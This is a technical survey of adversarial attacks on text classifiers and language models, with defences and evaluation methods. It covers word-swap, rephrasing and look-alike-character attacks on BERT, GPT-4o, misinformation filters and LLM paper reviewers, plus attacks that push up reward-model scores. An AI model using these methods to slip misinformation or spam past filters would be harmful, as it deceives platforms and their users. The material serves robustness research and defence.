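A defender can make transfer attacks harder without training on adversarial examples, but this may make query attacks easier. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) varied ordinary training settings, chiefly the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A low rate tends to produce a less smooth model, whose gradient changes quickly as the input changes. Examples made on smoother surrogates transfer less well to this model because the two models' gradients no longer align. The quick gradient changes can also bring the decision boundary closer to the image, so a query attack needs a smaller perturbation.

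They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers at a limit of 8 levels. The transfer attack used ten surrogates, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. A single network had these accuracies:

| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Combining several networks trained on separate parts of the data eased the conflict. With tuned settings, a combination of five networks kept 62% accuracy under the transfer attack and 44% under the query attack, with 87% on unaltered images. A single network with adversarial training kept more accuracy under the two attacks, about 69% and 68% respectively, but took much more computing time to train.

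All ten surrogates used default training settings, so the protection against transfer may be weaker if an attacker's surrogates also use a low learning rate.

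## Searching for a damaging change of words

A small gradient step from one word seldom reaches another. Suppose a classifier represents "good" by the vector (1.0, 0.2) and "decent" by (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the loss at "good" is (−2, 1). A step of 0.05 times the gradient leads to (0.9, 0.25). No word has that vector, and the nearest word is still "good". The attacker has to move all the way to another word's vector, but the gradient is reliable only close to the starting point.

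The attack therefore becomes a search through combinations. If a review has 20 words and each has ten acceptable synonyms, every position has 11 options and the review has 11²⁰ versions, about 6.7 × 10²⁰. At a thousand queries per second, testing them all would take about 21 billion years. Only 200 of these versions differ from the original in one word, 19,000 differ in two and 1.14 million in three. Changing only a few words makes the search much smaller, but it still far exceeds a budget of 50 or 100 queries.

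### Scoring every swap with one gradient

A white-box attacker can still use the gradient to compare whole swaps. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, write each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b at position i moves the 1 from one place to another. If the loss J were linear, it would change by

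∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾.

For a model that looks up embeddings, this equals the gradient at that position multiplied by the difference between the two word vectors. In the example above, replacing "good" with "decent" changes the vector by (−0.4, 0.6), so the estimated rise in the loss is (−2)(−0.4) + (1)(0.6) = 1.4. If "great" has the vector (1.2, 0.1), the estimate for that swap is −0.5, so the attacker would avoid it.

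One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, which is enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap. Measuring those effects exactly would take about 600,000 queries for a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000. The estimates can be wrong because each swap is a large change to the input, so HotFlip computes a new gradient after every swap. It also uses beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts for the next round. Greedy search keeps only one, so it is a beam search of width one, as *BeamAttack* (2023) notes.

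Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads text letter by letter. Using beam search with a width of ten, they fooled it on more than 90% of the articles, even when they required 90% confidence in the wrong label. The attack worked far less often when it swapped whole words to fool a classifier of film reviews. They allowed only one or two swaps, between words with very similar vectors and the same part of speech, and did not change words such as "the". This produced 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. The attacker had full access to the model, so the low rate probably reflects how few swaps the rules allowed. Success rates for text attacks depend on these rules as well as on the search.

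### Ranking the words first

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can find the influential words by deleting them. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built their attack TextFooler on this idea:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the classifier, and record how far the correct label's score falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.
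2. Sort the words by this number and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the top word, collect up to 50 close neighbours in a set of word vectors built to place synonyms together. Keep those that have the same part of speech and leave the whole sentence similar enough, according to a separate sentence-comparison model.
4. Query the classifier with each candidate. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, provided one does, and go on to the next word.

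The main target was BERT, a pretrained language network that researchers adapt to particular tasks.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
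| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack depends heavily on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on the short film reviews and 80.8% on the news topics. But the ranking takes one query per word, so the attack makes 885 queries on an 885-word article before it replaces anything.

The fake-news average also combines two different results. The attack easily made the classifier call a real article fake but had much more trouble making a fake one pass as real, which is what someone spreading false stories would want.

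### Two changes that work only together

TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers the correct label's score at that moment. This can make it miss a pair of changes that would succeed together. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "positive":

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| The film is funny and moving | 0.90 |
| The film is comical and moving | 0.92 |
| The film is funny and touching | 0.91 |
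| The film is comical and touching | 0.45 |

Each change raises the score when made alone, so the greedy search rejects both and never tests the two together. A beam search that keeps the two best one-word changes, even though both are worse than the original, finds the pair in the next round.

Greedy search can also fail because it never reconsiders a word it has replaced. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) adds two moves that can undo a bad early choice, either by restoring the original word or by exchanging one change for another. Plain greedy search had consistently lower success rates in the paper's tests. The extra moves wouldn't solve the example above, where every possible first step makes the score worse.

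Genetic search, which GenAttack uses on images, can find such pairs. The word attack by Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 altered texts. To alter a text, it picks a word at random, weighted toward words with many synonyms. It finds the eight nearest synonyms, uses a language model to select the four that best fit the context, and inserts the one that gives the wrong label the highest score. A child text takes each word from one of two parents and is then altered once more. If one parent contains "comical" and the other "touching", a child can inherit both. Trying four synonyms for each of 60 texts over up to 20 generations can take about 4,800 queries.

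The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy version that repeatedly made the same kind of alteration. The greedy version also chose its words at random, so the gap doesn't reflect greedy search alone. TextFooler is greedy too, but it ranks the words first, and it reached 99.7% on the same review collection and type of network. It changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 14.7% for the genetic attack. The two attacks had different rules for acceptable synonyms, however, so these results don't isolate the effect of the search method. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) addresses this problem by comparing search algorithms with the same allowed replacements or the same number of queries.

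### Sampling combinations with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels cannot rank words by their effect on a score. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) instead starts from a misclassified text, as HopSkipJump does with images. To produce this text, the attack replaces random words with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes. It then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the label wrong, and uses a genetic search to make the text more similar to the original.

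Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, use the same start but replace the genetic search with random sampling. At each step, LBA takes the current text x*, picks one of the positions changed at the start, and puts a random synonym there. It then calculates an acceptance rate for the new text x′:

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)]).

LBA accepts the candidate if α is larger than a random number between 0 and a constant β. With π(x*) = 0.12, π(x′) = 0.09, equal values of g and β = 1, it would accept the candidate three times out of four, even though the candidate's π is lower. It queries the target model only after accepting a candidate, so rejected candidates use no queries. An accepted text becomes the current one even if the model labels it correctly, and LBA stores the best adversarial example so far separately. The search can therefore reach a better combination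 through an unsuccessful text, and it can return to any position.

The value π is the product of two parts:

- **Importance of the position.** LBA counts how often each position was among those that changed the label in earlier successes. It turns the counts into weights with an exponential function, so one more success multiplies a position's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others.
- **Quality of the text.** This is a weighted sum of similarity to the original (0.25), reduction in the number of changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10), a measure of how unexpected a language model finds the text.

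The function g also depends on similarity. LBA adapts a standard technique, Metropolis–Hastings sampling, in which g is the probability of proposing one text from another and very long runs produce each text in proportion to π. Guo and colleagues appeal to this guarantee, but it doesn't apply to LBA, which draws its proposals at random and computes g separately. Even if it did apply, it would mean little after 50 queries, so the evidence for LBA comes from its experiments. The printed formula also rewards higher perplexity, which is presumably a mistake.

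Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each collection, based on what TextFooler typically needs. For short film reviews, these were 50, 100 and 150 queries, including those spent on the random start. With the smallest budgets, the results on BERT were:

| Texts | Queries | Success rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by next-best label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
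| News topics | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Business reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

All the label-only attacks had the same success rate because they used the same random start. LBA changes fewer words than the others, but this advantage shrinks as the query budget grows. With 150 queries on the short reviews, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and the next-best attack changed 14.4%. Most of the gain seems to come from the quality score. LBA changed 16.6% of the words without the importance weights and 19.6% without the quality score.

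TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of the short reviews within 50 queries, although it had access to the scores. It uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words, while a random start can change the label after a few queries.

With the same limit of 50 queries, LBA fooled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, on 71.7% of the short film reviews. It changed 19.8% of the words, or about four in a 20-word review, while the next-best attack changed 31.8%. On the longer business reviews, with a limit of 200 queries, LBA succeeded 50.7% of the time and changed 22.3% of the words. The exact target is uncertain, because the paper gives the version name of a smaller model for generating speech.

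Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label the sentiment of 50 short and 50 long altered reviews, made with the middle budget (100 queries for short reviews and 700 for long ones). The volunteers' labels matched the original sentiment 90.6% of the time for long reviews but only 70.4% for short ones. Both figures were higher than for the other label-only attacks. There is no human result for the unaltered reviews, so some of the mismatches may have been ordinary disagreement. Still, the attack probably changed the apparent sentiment of some short reviews, and those do not count as adversarial examples. LBA can also produce odd wording, such as changing "top notch" to "top buttocks" in one restaurant review.

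### Small edits taken from a rephrasing

Swapping single words rules out changes such as "is resulting in" to "has caused". A language model can supply them, but it usually rewrites more of the sentence than the attack needs. TREPAT, which Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, developed and later revised, breaks each rephrasing into separate edits:

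1. Split the text into sentences, and long sentences into phrases.
2. Ask a language model for five rephrasings of each piece, in a more formal or less formal style.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and record every run of words that differs as one edit. Discard edits that only add or delete words, or that replace too much of the text.
4. Apply the edits to the original text one at a time with a beam search of width five, guided by the classifier's confidence score.
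5. If no edits remain and the label hasn't changed, ask for new rephrasings of the best version so far.

In their example, a sentence on food prices yields three edits: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". Applied alone or in combination, these give seven altered versions, and the attacker may need only one of the edits. The language model runs on the attacker's side, so producing the rephrasings uses no queries.

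Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text because they estimated that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. They attacked classifiers for four kinds of misinformation. The table shows the share of texts on which each attack changed BERT's label. BERT-ATTACK is an earlier attack that ranks words by the effect of removing each one, then replaces them with suggestions from a language model.

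| Texts | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT | Whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumour threads | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news articles | 709 | 0.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it used all 50 queries to rank the words. When Przybyła and colleagues made it choose words in random order, it succeeded on 11.0% of the articles. TREPAT's lead on long texts therefore comes partly from skipping the ranking. Against a newer classifier with two billion parameters, BERT-ATTACK with random order succeeded on 27.8% of news articles and TREPAT on 15.0%, though BERT-ATTACK's texts were less similar to the originals.

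Rephrasings submitted whole, shown in the last column, succeeded more often than the small edits on all four tasks. But splitting them makes the changes smaller. On the propaganda sentences, splitting raised an automatic similarity score from 0.54 to 0.71.

Two linguists then compared TREPAT's texts with those of the strongest competing attack in 350 cases where both attacks had succeeded. Where they had a preference, they favoured TREPAT for preserving meaning in 64% of cases for propaganda, 66% for claims, 69% for rumours and 75% for news articles. They favoured it for naturalness in 53%, 40%, 52% and 59% of cases, respectively. On the cases that both linguists judged, they agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The naturalness results therefore show little difference between the attacks, except perhaps that TREPAT was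 worse on claims, where it tended to repeat itself, as in "american 1986 american movie". Because the linguists only compared the two attacks, their choices don't show how many of TREPAT's texts kept their meaning.

TREPAT needs the classifier's confidence scores, which social media sites don't normally show users. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement on purpose, so that a site could use TREPAT to test its own filter but an outsider couldn't use it directly.

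### Training on altered texts

Early attempts at adversarial training for text had very different results. Alzantot and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial reviews, added them to the training data and trained a new classifier. It labelled those reviews almost perfectly but was no more robust to new attacks. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to only 18.7%. Ebrahimi and colleagues' training helped more, cutting HotFlip's success rate against their letter-based classifier from 98.2% to 69.3%. They generated new examples throughout training, so the examples kept targeting the classifier's current weaknesses, whereas the other two groups used a fixed set. This may explain part of the difference, though attacks on letters and on words are hard to compare.

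In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one kind of attack helps against others. Their models give each text a score instead of a label. Retrievers and rerankers score how well a passage answers a search query, and reward models score a language model's answers. In most of the attacks, the attacker edits a bad text until it outscores a good one. In the last column of the table, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the text's score rises. The table shows attack success rates before and after training on a mixture of attacks.

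| Model | Simple letter and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 99.7% → 93.5% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 31.2% → 10.4% |
| Reranker | 94.2% → 80.8% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% |
| Reward model | 93.3% → 62.7% | 95.3% → 64.7% | 99.3% → 97.0% | 2.3% → 0.03% |

The editing attacks could take up to 512 steps and test 256 texts at each, or about 131,000 in total, so high success rates are unsurprising. The benefit of the training is clearer in the number of steps the attacks needed. With failed attacks counted as 512 steps, gradient-guided swaps needed an average of 151 steps against the trained reranker, up from 62, and 272 against the trained reward model, up from 94. Against the retriever, the average rose only from 16 to 24. The training did little harm to ordinary performance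 and slightly improved it for the retriever and the reranker.

Protection often failed to carry over from one kind of attack to another. A reranker trained only on gradient-guided swaps resisted those swaps much longer, but inserted sentences still raised its scores 21.8% of the time, compared with 21.1% before. Training only on inserted text reduced that figure to 0.2%, but gradient-guided swaps then succeeded in 52 steps instead of 62. Even with the mixture, no model became fully robust to any of the attacks.

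### Spotting the replaced words

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and screen its inputs. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ELECTRA, a public language model trained to spot words that another model had replaced. Word-swap attacks leave similar traces, because a synonym often fits its context slightly worse than the original word. The detector hides the five tokens that ELECTRA scores as most likely to be replacements and queries the classifier with and without them. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes by more than about 0.3.

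In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which switched the classifier's answer from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. Hiding the suspicious tokens switched the answer back to science and technology, with a confidence of 0.96. The classifier's confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 0.5, enough to flag the text. Hiding five tokens of an unaltered text usually has much less effect.

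Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on BERT classifiers with three text datasets and four word-swap attacks, including TextFooler. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught between 96.3% and 100% of the adversarial texts. That false-alarm rate is too high for a busy service. If one text in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would flag about 100 harmless texts for every attack it caught.

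The detector needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text. The test collections had median lengths of 44 words or more, and hiding five tokens could disturb a 20-word review much more. None of the four attacks was designed to evade this detector. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it and choose only replacements that it doesn't flag. The tests didn't include such an attack, or rephrasings like TREPAT's, which replace several words at once.

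## When a changed text still counts as the same text

Someone can change every pixel of a photograph by one brightness level out of 255 without anyone noticing, but anyone who compares two versions of a sentence can see that "film" has become "films" or that "good" has become "bad". A low enough limit on the size of changes to an image practically ensures that its correct label stays the same. Researchers working on text have to decide which visible changes to allow, much as speech researchers have to decide how audible a change may be.

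In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four constraints for deciding whether a changed text still counts as the same text. They illustrated each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The new text means the same as the old one | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
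| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Absence of suspicion | Readers would not suspect that someone altered the text | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The last version keeps the meaning, but "gonna" dates from two centuries after Shakespeare. Whether a text looks suspicious depends on where it appears, since a sentence that is normal in a small child's homework would stand out in an academic paper. Attackers rarely need to meet all four constraints. A student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar because a teacher will read the essay too. Someone distributing a pirated document may not care if readers notice the alterations, because the readers also want the document.

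An adversarial example has to keep its correct label, but not necessarily its meaning. A change that preserves one usually preserves the other. However, a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English should change its answer when "why" becomes "wherefore", even though the meaning is the same. Changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news report makes the report false but doesn't change its topic, so a topic classifier should give the same answer.

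### From a high success rate to a fragile model

Papers on text attacks often argue that a model must be fragile because an attack on it succeeds so often. For a single text, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model gave the original text x its correct label y.
2. The attack produced a text x′ to which the model gives a different label.
3. The correct label of x′ is still y.
4. The model is therefore wrong about x′.

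If an attack can do this for most texts, using changes someone might really make, the model is fragile. A computer can check the first two steps, and most reported success rates count only those. The third needs a human reader. If that step fails, the model may have been right to change its answer.

The synonym attack TextFooler produced several such cases. In one film review, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. Many readers would agree with the new label, yet the change counts as a success for the attack.

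### What readers thought of the altered texts

To find out how common this was, Morris and colleagues collected successful examples from TextFooler and from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Online workers saw the original and altered versions side by side, with the differences highlighted. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers required an average of 4 (agree), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

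The wording of the question affects how people judge whether a changed text still means the same thing. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar if they share nearly all their words, even when a single changed word reverses the meaning.

Many of the texts also violated the other constraints. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers shown a mixture of original and altered short film reviews identified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they mistook 43% of the altered reviews for real ones.

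A changed text can get a low rating for meaning and still have the same correct label. In Alzantot and colleagues' own test, volunteers usually still recognised the original sentiment, although the same attack got the lower rating here. Both results can be right, because a 200-word film review can lose many details and still be plainly hostile. The ratings show that these attacks often changed the meaning, but they probably overstate how often the third step of the argument fails for long reviews.

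### Stricter rules

Morris and colleagues then attacked BERT using TextFooler's search with stricter rules. TextFooler accepts a replacement if the cosine similarity between the two word vectors is at least 0.5. They raised this threshold to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between vectors for the whole passages, and added the grammar checker. They chose both thresholds by asking people which changes preserved the meaning.

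| Texts | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On two further collections, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, success fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%.

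Almost all of the drop in success rate came from the rules about meaning. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset, while removing the rule on word vectors raised it from 10.6% to 52.9% on short film reviews and from 5.3% to 74.6% on business reviews.

Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because vector similarity is only a rough measure of meaning, and a threshold high enough to exclude most bad replacements also excludes some good ones. The strict attack searches a small set of near-synonyms, so when it fails, an acceptable rewording that would fool the model may still exist. Some of its successes also show real errors. In a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" changed the classifier's answer from negative to positive.

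TextFooler's looser rules on synonyms also explained why it had seemed better than the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. Under the strict rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. The greedy search's advantage is that it needs far fewer queries, an average of 77 under TextFooler's rules compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

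Invalid examples can also affect adversarial training, because a text whose meaning has reversed enters the training data with the wrong label. Adding 7,382 TextFooler examples to the short film reviews slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews, while adding 825 examples made under the strict rules slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust. Robustness varied considerably between training runs, and Morris and colleagues suggest the improvement Jin and colleagues reported may have come from a single lucky run.

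### Seven texts in a hundred

Later attacks had the same problem. In 2024, six teams entered a competition to fool classifiers for five kinds of misinformation, which Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. The organisers gave each altered text the score

score = C × M × S.

C is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 otherwise. M is the similarity in meaning, as measured by BLEURT, a language model trained to imitate human ratings. S is 1 minus the share of characters that differ. A text that changed the label and had an M of 0.84 and an S of 0.97 would score 0.81.

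The organisers also had people judge some of the texts. From each team's entry, they randomly drew 100 successful attacks on an adversarially trained classifier. All the attacks came from the fact-checking task, in which the classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. One organiser and one participant labelled each pair of texts as having the same meaning, having a changed meaning or making no sense, and another organiser settled disagreements.

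An extended version of BeamAttack, which could delete words as well as replace them, had the lowest result. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report that the meaning was preserved in 7% of its sampled texts and changed in 63%, and that the other 30% made no sense. They add that 96% of the sample came from attacks on the adversarially trained classifier. On that classifier and task, BeamAttack's average BLEURT score was 0.84.

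The sample was a hard test. The organisers chose fact-checking because even a small edit can change whether a claim is true, and their guidelines counted a changed name, year or place as a changed meaning. The same edit might matter much less in a long partisan article. With 100 texts, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

BeamAttack's result was also unusually bad. The organisers' *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains 680 labelled pairs, and in 318 of them (47%) the changed text kept the original's meaning. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

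The team with the best automatic score did almost as badly as BeamAttack when people judged its texts. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11% of the team's texts kept their meaning, although their automatic similarity scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. The team members then examined some of the changes themselves and found that about half introduced false information, such as turning a professional athlete into a "professional maid". About a quarter were negations, and only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

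One of the negations changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". If the evidence mentions the soundtrack, it refutes the original claim and supports the new one. The classifier should therefore change its answer, but the attack scores higher in the competition when it does.

Lewoniewski and colleagues point out that their texts had six sentences on average, so most of each text kept its meaning. This defence is reasonable for a long article but weak for fact-checking, where reversing a single claim can reverse the correct label even if the evidence stays the same.

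### Why automatic scores miss a reversal

The scores are high partly because of averaging. According to Lewoniewski and colleagues, BLEURT splits a long text into sentences, compares them pair by pair and averages the results. If five of six sentences are unchanged and score 1, and the sixth now means the opposite and scores 0.4, the average is still 0.9.

Antonyms appear in similar contexts, so they can also score well individually, and language models often suggest them as replacements. BeamAttack takes its candidates from a model that predicts which words fit a gap, and "did" fits the gap in the sentence about the soundtrack as well as "did not". Fazla and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the changed meanings and suspect that deleting words caused many of the nonsensical texts.

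BeamAttack also uses BLEURT to choose its final text from several that fool the classifier. This favours texts that BLEURT rates as more similar to the original than they are, so a high BLEURT score afterwards is weak evidence that the attack preserved the meaning.

Some researchers still rely on such scores. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered scientific papers to get better ratings from language models acting as reviewers. They measured the changes with BERTScore, which matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Sentences altered by TextFooler averaged 0.989 and those altered by BERT-ATTACK averaged 0.983, and they called most of the changes semantically faithful.

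One of its examples contradicts this. BERT-ATTACK changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery" in a sentence of 20 words. Suppose the 19 unchanged words each score 1, and "implicit" and "explicit" have a similarity of 0.7. The sentence's average score is then 0.985, although it now describes a different method. A fair reviewer might still give the paper the same rating, so the changed sentence could be an adversarial example even though it isn't faithful to the original.

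BERTScore is also high for largely unrelated texts. Lin and colleagues found an average of 0.847 between human reviews of different papers, slightly more than the 0.840 between reviews of the same paper. A score of 0.98 is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Morris and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.98, but for a different measure, and they had checked it against readers' judgements.

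*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack that cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%. The attack changed 20.7% of the words, and the altered reviews' similarity to the originals, measured automatically, averaged 0.84. The researchers had no readers rate the altered texts, but they print some examples. In these, an older attack moved a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday, and another changed a "powerful" piece of filmmaking into a "short" one. They also found that all the attacks they tested replaced names, for instance swapping Melbourne for other Australian cities.

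The researchers behind LBA and TREPAT, by contrast, did have people judge their texts.

### What a spammer needs

Strict constraints can also lead researchers to underestimate the threat. Spammers don't mind if readers notice odd spelling, as long as they understand the offer. The 2024 competition's organisers expect people to modify a rejected post and try again. If the post's intended readers already agree with it, they may forgive clumsy wording. Morris and colleagues accept that some attackers need fewer or looser constraints.

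Singh and colleagues extend this argument to testing. They write that developers in fields such as medicine or finance may want the most damaging attack available, even if its changes are unrealistic.

This is a good argument against always requiring correct grammar, high overlap with the original or text that doesn't look suspicious. It is much weaker against requiring that the meaning be preserved, because a spammer gains nothing if the changes turn the offer into nonsense. A developer also learns little from an altered text unless the model's answer to it is wrong.

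Morris and colleagues' grammar checker barely affected the success rate, so a spammer who accepts bad grammar would gain little from removing the checker. But the spammer may also accept loose synonyms that the 0.9 threshold excludes, in which case the success rate probably lies between the strict and original figures.

### Misspellings and look-alike characters

An attacker who only needs to be understood can also alter letters. Readers can easily recognise "vacicne" as "vaccine", but a classifier may split the misspelling into unfamiliar tokens.

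*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* classes TextFooler as a realistic attack and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, as an unrealistic one. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) say that an attacker must be able to make a realistic change, and that the change must largely preserve the meaning, look plausible to people and survive any processing before the text reaches the model. Misspellings may fail the last two conditions, because readers notice them and a spelling corrector can undo them. But TextFooler often fails to preserve the meaning, and that matters more to a spammer than either of those failures.

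Misspellings fooled classifiers less often than replaced words did. In the results that Fazla and colleagues compiled, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed BERT's label on 23% to 53% of texts, with the lowest rate for rumours and the highest for fact-checking. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces whole words, succeeded on 44% to 96%. The gap is hard to interpret because these rates include cases where changing words also changed the correct label. Even a 23% success rate could be useful to a spammer who can send many messages.

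Look-alike characters come closest to the invisible changes possible in images. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts but has a different code, so a classifier receives a different word. One team in the 2024 competition relied on such substitutions. It came last in the automatic ranking, but human judges ranked its texts highly for preserving the original content. BLEURT may have contributed to the low score, because it is a language model and receives the same unfamiliar tokens as the classifier.

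Defenders can try to reverse these changes before classification. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on detectors of machine-written text. Preserving the meaning matters less in this task, because a machine-written text is still machine-written if its facts change. The character attacks inserted look-alikes and invisible zero-width characters. The defence removed the zero-width characters and applied a standard conversion that replaces variant forms of a character, such as full-width letters, with the ordinary form.

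Li and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a machine-written text a higher score than a human-written one, so guessing would give 50%. Under the character attacks, normalisation raised the result for the earlier detector with the best overall results from 52.7% to 61.4%, and for their own detector from about 72% to 74.9%. An older method that uses only how highly a language model ranks each word reached 65.5% without normalisation, although it averaged only 54.5% over all types of attack.

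Normalisation helped, but the earlier detector still did worse than under any other type of attack in the benchmark. Its lowest score under those other attacks was 70.2%. This is possibly because the standard conversion leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, since it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. A defender could add a table of look-alikes from different alphabets, but would have to avoid damaging text that is really in Russian or Greek.

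## Altering a speech recording so that a recogniser mishears it

An attacker can make tiny changes to a speech recording, as with an image, but speech is harder to attack because a recogniser can output any sentence, while an image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. In a targeted attack, every word of the output must match the sentence the attacker chose.

### A loss for whole transcripts

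Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech adjusts all the samples of a recording together until the system outputs the chosen phrase. The attack uses the loss with which developers train such systems, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss:

CTC(x, t) = −log Pr(t | x),

where Pr(t | x) is the total probability of all frame sequences that reduce to the phrase t once the decoder has merged repeats and deleted blanks. Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each the network gives the letter "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three sequences reduce to "a": a, a (0.16), a, blank (0.24) and blank, a (0.24). Their total is 0.64, so the loss for "a" is −ln 0.64 = 0.45. The attacker doesn't have to decide which frame should contain the letter, because making any of the three sequences more probable lowers the loss.

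The attack then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ.

The constant c sets how much the target phrase matters relative to the size of the change. The limit τ applies to loudness, which Carlini and Wagner measure at the highest peak of each signal. Whenever the attack finds a perturbation that works, it lowers τ and continues from there, until it can't find a quieter one.

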